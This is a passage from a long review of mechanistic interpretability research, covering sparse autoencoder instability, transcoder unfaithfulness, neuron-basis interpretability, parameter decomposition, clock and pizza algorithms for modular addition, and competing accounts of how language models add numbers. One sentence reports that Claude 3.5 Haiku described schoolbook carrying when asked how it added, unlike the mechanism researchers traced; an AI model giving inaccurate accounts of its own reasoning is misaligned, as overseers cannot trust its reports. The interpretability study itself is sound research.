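Bushnaq used a different comparison in a public debate in September 2023 with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had recently published a critique of interpretability research. In the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Bushnaq imagines a record of the transistors in a laptop's processor. He says a reverse engineer should first look for a general mapping from transistors to assembly code, the readable form of a processor's instructions, and that it would be a mistake to ask whether a given transistor is "a Safari-related transistor". With that mapping, the engineer can see that the browser and the operating system are separate programs that barely interact, each made of functions that a person can understand in isolation.

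Bushnaq objected to labelling single neurons a few weeks before *Towards Monosemanticity* came out. An SAE applies a general mapping before anyone writes a label, as Bushnaq recommended, but training doesn't choose that mapping based on how the network computes.

Bushnaq expects a better mapping to exist because networks generalise. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. A polynomial with that many adjustable numbers, fitted to the same text, would fail on new text. GPT-3 handles new text well, so Bushnaq infers that the algorithm inside it has a much shorter description than its weights.

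Segerie replied with a well-known analysis of how GPT-2, a smaller model, decides whether to continue a sentence with "John" or "Mary". The circuit for this one choice was huge, and it still didn't explain all of the model's performance. Segerie also doubted that language has exact rules, since even a definition of "human" tends to have counterexamples. And some of what a network knows may be like the chess endgames that strong players memorise, which have no short description. Segerie thought it would be easier to write a readable program from scratch, with the help of language models, than to extract one from GPT-4.

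Bushnaq answered that memorised facts are the easy part, because researchers can treat them as a database and concentrate on how the network selects what to look up. Bushnaq said the description of the John-and-Mary circuit was long and untidy because researchers had split the model into attention heads and neurons, which might not match its real divisions.

That explanation predicts that better units will give shorter and more complete accounts. The argument from generalisation is a less useful guide to the remaining work. A description a hundred times shorter than GPT-3's weights would still contain more than a billion numbers, and a person might not be able to follow it.

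### Dictionaries that change with size and starting point

Two engineers who decompile the same binary may choose different names, but they should agree about most of the variables. Researchers can run a similar test on SAEs by training several on the same model and comparing their features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. Some features could replace similar ones already in the smaller dictionary. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. The researchers then trained another SAE on the feature directions themselves, and it split many of them into parts, such as a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So small dictionaries are incomplete,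 and the features in large ones often aren't basic units. The drawing model would give the same pattern if a larger dictionary split "giraffe" into fat and thin ones.

Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random numbers from which training starts. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than those that keep only the k strongest features. An earlier, informal comparison found an average similarity above 0.95 between each feature and its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary, but that test is more lenient because many features can have the same nearest counterpart.

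Some of this instability may be harmless. A map of London by borough and a map by postcode can both be accurate. But neither map shows which division local government uses to collect taxes. Similarly, a dictionary can describe the activations accurately without showing whether its features are the variables the network uses.

Good labels don't show that the network uses the features either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers whose weights were random numbers. These networks had learned nothing, yet their features scored about as well on an automated test of labels as features from trained models did. In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a small language model, researchers read the features themselves and saw a difference between the trained and randomised versions. Most features from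 the randomised model had no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones were active on a single token, such as "man". When the researchers kept the trained vector for each token and randomised everything else, they also found features for groups such as "make", "makes" and "making".

A label like "the word 'man'" is accurate and easy to test, which may explain the high scores. The feature exists because the word recurs in the text, and a random network passes along some trace of each word. So a high score is evidence that the label describes the feature correctly, but not that the network learned to use the feature.

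The part of each activation that a dictionary leaves unexplained can also matter more than one would expect from the usual statistics. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replace the residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tend to report the damage as a change in loss, the measure of prediction error, but a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Leo Gao, who had trained very large SAEs at OpenAI, and Neel Nanda both basically agreed, though Nanda noted that it is difficult to convert a loss into an amount of computing power. To study a circuit of SAE features, researchers need reconstructions at several layers at once, which could make the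 damage worse.

A direction may not even be the right kind of unit. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the activations. It also describes pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Neither should happen if a direction always stands for one concept and its strength for how much of that concept is present. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so they show what is possible, not how often a dictionary's features behave this way. But the "AI self-disclaimer" feature that made a small Qwen model write like a contemplative philosopher came from an ordinary dictionary.

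### Imitating a layer by a different method

An SAE only reconstructs a network's activations, while a transcoder approximates the computation in an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input, using a few active features at a time. The features in one transcoder have fixed connections to those in the next, which makes transcoders convenient for building attribution graphs. But a transcoder can match a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does.

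*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a 2025 note from Anthropic, shows this with a network small enough for researchers to know exactly how it works. The network takes a list of numbers and gives the absolute value of each one. It needs two neurons for each number x, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If most of the numbers in each input are zero, a transcoder trained on this network finds the same two features for each number. But suppose one input, with a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros elsewhere, appears many times in the training data. The network handles it with three active neurons, one for each place. The transcoder can instead use one new feature that is active near this input and produces all three 1s together. The SAE's sparsity penalty would be 3 for three separate features, but √3, or about 1.7, for the combined feature. If the input is common enough, this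 reduction outweighs the small errors that the change causes elsewhere.

The network took three absolute values, but anyone who read the transcoder would then think it had recognised a familiar input and recalled the answer. The transcoder's outputs match the network's, but they respond differently when an input changes. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's first output rises to 1.1 and the other two stay at 1. In the transcoder, the combined feature can make all three outputs rise. Researchers can therefore discourage the false solution by also training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs.

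Ordinary text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and famous quotations, so training similarly favours memorisation in a language model's transcoder.

A February 2026 post argued that training also pushes cross-layer transcoders towards unfaithful circuits, because each feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. In the Kobe Bryant question, suppose the model works out "California" in one MLP layer and uses it to work out "Sacramento" in a later one. A faithful account needs active features in both layers. But a cross-layer transcoder could let the earlier features write "Sacramento" directly into the later layer's output, which uses one fewer active feature and so lowers the penalty. The attribution graph would then show one step instead of the model's two.

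So a graph with few features isn't necessarily a better account of what the network did, though this doesn't mean that any particular graph is wrong. Researchers can test for the missing step in the original model, for instance by replacing its representation of California with that of Texas and seeing whether the answer changes to "Austin".

### The return to neurons

All of these problems come from studying a second network instead of the model itself. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers could return to the model's own neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and they built a method for tracing circuits through them.

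Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the boldest case in October. In 2019, Cammarata helped find the image-model circuit that introduced the field to superposition. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. In the last layer of the same model, InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy for people to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the model with a better architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were.

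Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. From these audits, Cammarata roughly estimates that about 90% of the halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

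Some of this difference comes from better tools and newer models, and some from the method of counting. One neuron detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job that grew. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated jobs until a closer look showed that it was often active when the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Each case is persuasive, but a researcher who looks hard enough can probably find a connection between many pairs of uses. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

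*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, provides firmer measurements. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model, given only the description, could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

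That last test is fairly easy. A neuron for Colorado would pass it with the description "American places", because random text is mostly about other things. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron, used its description to simulate its activity token by token, and put the simulated activity back into the model. This repaired 73% of the damage they thought could be repaired. Both the simulation and the claim that neurons are readable apply mainly to strong activations, which the researchers define as those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

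The main published criticism is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026). It points out that the 92.2% figure leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If researchers rank all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12% are enough to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. This is still a small share, so the correction doesn't overturn the finding.

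The group's results for 23 open models, using the same limit on loss, matter more for the remaining work. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear description, a full account of one token in the largest model would involve about 286,000 neurons. The group plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate but hasn't done so yet.

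In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in text about the author of the fourth Gospel and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, so this is another label that leaves out what the neuron does. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

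Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Facts therefore seem to be spread across many neurons but still readable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by the same researchers, reports that steering models with neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs worked about as well as trained methods. That would be surprising if the descriptions were mostly wrong.

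There is also evidence on the other side. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares neurons in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, with the directions along which its activations vary most. The neurons gave explanations that were less complete and that people found harder to interpret. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata argues that neurons became easier to read as architectures improved.

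### What readable neurons would leave to do

If neurons are good units, researchers can describe both the network's vocabulary and its mechanism in terms of neurons. A neuron's incoming weights determine what activates it, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds. Researchers wouldn't have to ask whether a unit exists in the network or would reappear if they retrained the dictionary, and they would have no reconstruction error. They could try to read the connections between neurons as Olah read the one from wheels to cars.

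But most neurons in a language model are connected only through the residual stream, less directly than those in the car example. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the neurons may be free of superposition while the residual stream is not, because the residual stream has to hold far more information. Some of the connections between neurons would then be accidental. These are the interference weights that worried the team behind the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

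Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, reports connections like this in a real language model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. The researchers replaced its MLP neurons with transcoder features and calculated the direct connections between all the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs. They call these roughly 331 million connections virtual weights.

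For example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" by adding "E" after "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, though it usually does no harm because other connections outweigh it. Someone who read the largest weights as the model's rules would therefore start with one that never improves its predictions.

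To separate useful connections from accidental ones, the researchers measured how much each connection changes the model's output and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. Neither can be determined from the weight alone. In another case, a feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its strongest incoming connections come from positions in the text. Position still has little effect on the feature, because the direct connections from positions and the ones that pass through attention nearly cancel out, leaving a roughly constant amount.

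Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But even after the larger cut, which removes most of the accidental connections between readable features, about 50 million connections remain. That is roughly seventeen times as many as the original model's weights, which they are meant to explain. The Transformer Circuits Thread researchers suspect that better units would reduce this number.

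### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, so it looks for the program's instructions before its variables. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as finding parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey at Goodfire developed a stronger version, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and used it on a complete but small language model.

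VPD writes each grid of weights W as a sum of very simple grids, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, one that it reads and one that it writes. When W acts on an activation vector x, the result is

W x = u₁(v₁ · x) + u₂(v₂ · x) + u₃(v₃ · x) + … + remainder

The first term measures how much of the direction v₁ is in x and adds that much of u₁ to the result. This is close to an instruction in a program. There can be more subcomponents than W has rows or columns, so the method can separate instructions that overlap.

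There are infinitely many ways to write W as such a sum, and VPD chooses among them by testing which parts the network can do without. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). Training then weakens or removes the unnecessary subcomponents and checks that the output stays the same, while pushing down the number of important ones.

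Under VPD, the output should stay the same when any combination of unnecessary subcomponents is removed, not just when all of them are. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to some quantity and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would count both as unnecessary. But removing only one would change the result by 5, so the network is using both. VPD therefore searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and trains the decomposition to reduce that change. The earlier method tried only random combinations.

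In the drawing model, this should favour the qualities over the animals. The later layers have weights that read furriness and tail length, but none dedicated to reading "giraffe". The training objective also discourages splitting one instruction into many near-copies, which would be the equivalent of "fat giraffe".

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. It gave a better tradeoff than transcoders between the number of active parts and the accuracy of the model's output. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoders, and it split them less often. VPD also worked on attention layers, which SAEs and transcoders have had trouble with, and found computations spread over several attention heads. To test their understanding, the researchers edited the weights that the model uses to predict emoticons, and the predictions changed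 as they expected.

Others have started to use the same decomposition. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned the model by adjusting only chosen subcomponents. Results improved immediately when the selection was narrowed to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. Linsefors notes that VPD found fewer working subcomponents in the model's MLP layers than those layers have neurons. If the layers held many more instructions than neurons, one would expect the opposite. This gives some support to the return to neurons, and it comes from a method that doesn't assume neurons are the right units.

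*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the forum post that announced VPD, describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. It hasn't yet been shown to work on one, and the model it was tested on has 67 million weights, thousands of times fewer than many current models. The post also reports that VPD's search for damaging combinations mattered a lot for identifying which parts the model was really using. The VPD team thinks this casts doubt on the many circuits that other researchers have found without such a search.

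A commenter on the post also worried that VPD favours parts that matter on only a few tokens, while the computations of most interest for safety might be active much of the time. For instance, a model steering a whole conversation towards some goal might use the same circuit on nearly every token. Dividing the weights into rarely needed parts could then break up that circuit or leave it as one large part that nobody can interpret.

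## Two algorithms that share the same features

Even if every entry in a feature dictionary were a variable the network really uses, researchers might still not know what the network does with those variables, just as the names in the bank's payment program fit three different rules. Small networks trained to add numbers are good for checking this because researchers can try every possible input.

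### Numbers on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way with the numbers 0 to 58. After 58 the count returns to 0, so 30 + 40 is 11. Mathematicians call this addition modulo p, with p = 59. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores each possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest score.

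Many of these networks learned to represent each number as a point on a circle. The number a has two features, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of its point. The constant w is 2πk/59, where k is a whole number called the frequency. If k is 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, like the hours on a clock face. If k is 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

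Only about a third of the one-layer networks learned clear circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. But even networks with the same circles can add in different ways.

### The clock and the pizza

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described one method, which Zhong and colleagues named the clock. It adds the angles of the two points by multiplying their coordinates, using two standard identities:

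cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the point for a + b. The network compares that point with the point for each possible answer:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

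The second method, the pizza, averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average is the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The part in the large brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front depends on how far apart a and b are, and it sets the midpoint's distance from the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices.

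The direction is at half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double it. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The score is then approximately

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by one extra factor. With k = 1, we can see its effect by comparing 15 + 16 and 30 + 1, which both equal 31. On the circle, 15 and 16 are neighbours, but 30 and 1 are almost opposite each other, at about 183 and 6 degrees.

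| Sum | Clock, score for 31 | Clock, score for 32 | Pizza, score for 31 | Pizza, score for 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 + 16 | 1 | 0.9943 | 0.9986 | 0.9929 |
| 30 + 1 | 1 | 0.9943 | 0.0266 | 0.0265 |

Both algorithms give 31 the highest score for both sums. But for 30 + 1, w(a − b)/2 is about 88.5 degrees, so the pizza algorithm's signal falls to about 0.027 of its full strength. Its score for 31 is then only 0.00015 higher than its score for 32, a difference that very little noise could reverse.

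Other frequencies make up for this, because two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely had circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For 30 + 1, the extra factor on these circles is about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. If the three circles counted equally, 31 would score 0.91 and the next-highest answers, 7 and 55, would score 0.70. When the researchers kept only one of the circles, the network got 32.8% of all sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

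The network had also learned three extra circles, each with twice the spacing of one of the main ones. Doubling the spacing brings opposite numbers together. With k = 2, for instance, 30 sits at place 60, which is the same as place 1, and the number 1 sits next to it at place 2. With all six circles, the network got every sum right.

The clock has no weak pairs of this kind, but it also benefits from several circles, because neighbouring answers score almost the same on a slow circle. The network in which researchers first found the clock combined five frequencies, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

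### Telling the two apart

Networks of both kinds answered every test sum correctly, so Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the methods apart. In a pizza network, the correct answer's score should depend on a − b. They measured how much this score varied among pairs with the same difference and divided that by its variation over all pairs. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network, where the difference between the numbers explained most of the variation, and 0.85 for a clock network.

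A second test relied on the pizza algorithm adding its two points together before doing anything else. A small change to the point for a should therefore affect the scores in the same way as the same change to the point for b. The agreement between the two effects was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. The researchers also isolated each of the pizza network's main circles and compared the scores it produced with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the clock formula for about 75%.

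Which method a network learned depended largely on its attention layer. Ordinary attention multiplies quantities computed from different positions, which the clock method requires. The researchers replaced some or all of it with constant attention, which can only average such quantities. Networks tended to learn the clock when most of their attention was ordinary and the pizza when most of it was constant. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods.

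The input features alone therefore don't show which algorithm a network uses. Features from later stages could, because the two methods differ in what they compute next. A dictionary that covered every stage would contain the midpoint in one network and the full sum of the angles in the other. Researchers would still need more than the dictionary's labels, because both methods end up with features for the position of a + b on the circle, and the label "the sum is 31" would fit either. To see the difference, they would have to compare the feature's strength on 15 + 16 with its strength on 30 + 1.

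### A dispute about the clock

Researchers now disagree about whether networks learn a clean clock. For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the two original networks and examined the inputs to the neurons after the attention layer, grouping the neurons by frequency. A clock should produce a ring there, because its sums lie on the circle, but both networks produced a filled disc, as midpoints do. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave much the same result, and the team concluded that the two designs use the same algorithm.

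Their results still show some difference between the designs. On the two measures from the 2023 study, networks with ordinary attention and those with constant attention overlap a good deal but have different distributions. A few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also respond directly to a + b, as if attention had already done some of the clock's multiplication.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes networks that look more like clocks. Trained on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules, they scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on the measure for which the original clock network scored 0.85. Scores this high mean that the network's output for the correct answer hardly depends on a − b. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found high scores in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. In those networks the neurons' inputs form a torus,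 the surface of a doughnut, rather than the clock's ring or the pizza's disc. So a high score rules out a simple pizza but doesn't show that the network computes the sum as the clock does.

A good fit to a formula doesn't prove which algorithm produced the scores either. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the clock and pizza formulas each explained 81% of the variance in artificial scores generated by the other method.

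Part of the dispute is about how different two methods must be to count as two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disc and the torus as different ways of doing one general calculation, which maps a pair of numbers to a point on a circle. This fairly describes all these networks, but it doesn't predict that 30 + 1 will be harder than 15 + 16 for some of them. These are about the simplest networks anyone studies. Researchers have had all their weights and a nearly complete account of their input features since 2023, but still disagree about the middle step.

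### How many circuits fit one behaviour

Different networks used the clock and pizza methods. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked instead how many explanations fit a single network. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic compute XOR, including "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x".

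The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations, and found 536 on average.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with ones from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

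When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, but adding functions beyond four didn't noticeably lower it further. A language model is far larger than these networks but also does far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results how many explanations would fit one of its behaviours.

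Some of the alternatives probably pass only because the test is lenient. If a network uses two paths that can each compute XOR, either path will pass when the rest of the network is removed. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out, which would exclude many such cases. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one.

They also ask whether it matters that there are several explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics give the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Researchers could treat explanations of a network the same way if the explanations agreed on every input and every intervention. The clock and pizza algorithms don't agree, since only one has weak pairs.

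*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to language models, studying a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to continue with D. An automated method searched each model for the circuit several times, using common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others. The 75 circuits it found looked different from one another, and those for rare tokens were larger.

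The differences mattered very little. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them. So two different circuit diagrams may describe one mechanism, and some of the variety comes from the search method. The circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP layers, though, so the study can't rule out differences between the features inside them.

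Other results are less reassuring. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the alternative circuits did not work equally well when swapped for one another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. One of the paper's experiments switched neurons off in two standard ways, by setting them to zero and by replacing their activity with that from other inputs, and the two methods gave completely different results about which neurons mattered.

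### Three accounts of addition in language models

Researchers have also published several explanations of how language models do addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One adds approximate values, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, rather than the method the researchers had traced.

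The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in text with no visible sum. In one case, Claude was predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9, gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

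Features for a sum can also help the model reach a different answer. When Claude completed a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer "9". The same features, which would keep the same label, also activated later features that used 9 as an intermediate step towards 27.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers below 100. They found that each model represents a number as a point on a generalised helix, a coil that combines several circles with a straight line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Position on the 2-number circle shows whether a number is odd or even, and position on the 10-number circle gives its last digit. Position along the straight line increases with the number.

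The researchers tested the helix by giving GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then restoring the original number's representation. Restoring a representation calculated from the helix alone recovered about 86% as much of the original answer's score as restoring the model's own activations. Attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer.

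Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied single neurons and found a "bag of heuristics", a collection of many simple rules that each favour certain answers. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of 158, as do other neurons that respond to different patterns in the two numbers.

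The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons for each operation into these types. Removing the neurons whose rules applied to a given sum reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

| Account | Models | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel approximate and last-digit paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder features |
| Number helices | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Circles and a line fitted to the activations |
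| Bag of heuristics | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Single neurons |

The helix and bag-of-heuristics accounts are mostly different interpretations of similar models. Two of the models are the same in both studies, and a third is nearly the same. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) nonetheless places the helix account in an algorithmic camp and the bag of heuristics in an opposing one.

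The readings are also partly compatible. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic when viewed alone, but it could also be responding to one position on the circle that repeats every ten numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important addition neurons with repeating patterns of this kind, the model kept roughly 75% of its original performance. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also found that the few neurons Llama uses for addition fall into groups based on how often their patterns repeat.

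They still disagree about whether one general rule explains what the neurons do. Nikankin and colleagues accept that repeating features play a part, but think they give only a partial view of a more complicated mechanism. If they are right, the model has memorised each neuron's rule, and researchers would have to list the rules one by one. If the model instead uses a single method for adding helices, researchers could derive most of the rules from it.

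Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model, and the evidence about it comes from a different kind of unit, but its two paths resemble a division that *Close enough?* (2026) describes from earlier work on other language models. In that division, slowly repeating features give the approximate size of the answer, and quickly repeating features give the part that wraps around.

Models that read numbers one digit at a time, such as Gemma 2 9B, must differ more because they need some way to combine the digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined sums of several multi-digit numbers and found that the activations for each output digit separate further by the amount carried from the previous column. Neither the helix study nor the bag-of-heuristics study covers this step, because both used numbers that the model reads as single tokens.

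As with the small networks, finding the helices doesn't establish which algorithm the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method a clock, but they couldn't isolate the calculation that turns the helices for a and b into the one for a + b. They suspect that it uses the clock's identities and acknowledge that a method like the pizza is possible. The test that distinguished the clock from the pizza in small networks might help here. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, 31 and 26 are opposite each other, so only averaging their points would give no information from that circle about the last digit of their sum.

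## Neuroscience's catalogues of what neurons respond to

Neuroscientists have faced a similar gap for more than sixty years. They can often find out what a brain cell responds to, but it is much harder to find out what other cells do with its response.

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found cells that fire when an edge at a particular angle appears in a particular part of the animal's view. Simple cells stop firing if the edge moves a little, while complex cells keep firing. Neuroscientists have since described the tuning of many other cells, meaning how each cell's firing changes with what the animal or person perceives. Some cells respond to faces. Others, in the human temporal lobe, respond to Jennifer Aniston or the Sydney Opera House. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) compares these cells with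 the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude.

Sceptics can use this history to argue that even a very good feature dictionary probably leaves most of a model's computation unexplained. Neuroscientists have had catalogues of what neurons respond to for decades and still can't explain how most of the brain's circuits compute. Feature dictionaries are also catalogues of responses, because most of their labels summarise the texts that activate a feature.

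In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw a close parallel between visual neuroscience and research on image models. Image-model researchers, like the visual neuroscientists before them, began by finding units that respond to recognisable things. They later learned that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it, although some readable units do matter. Hu and colleagues conclude that what a component responds to, what it does and how the components work together are separate questions.

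How much we can learn about AI from this history depends on why neuroscientists got stuck. They may have lacked data, since they can record only some of the cells and usually can't see how those cells are connected. AI researchers don't have that problem. But if tuning is the wrong kind of evidence for explaining a computation, collecting more of it won't help in either field.

### How complete the catalogue is

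The best-known estimate is of the primary visual cortex (V1), where Hubel and Wiesel found their edge cells. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a 2004 talk based on work with David Field, Olshausen reached the 85% figure by multiplying two numbers.

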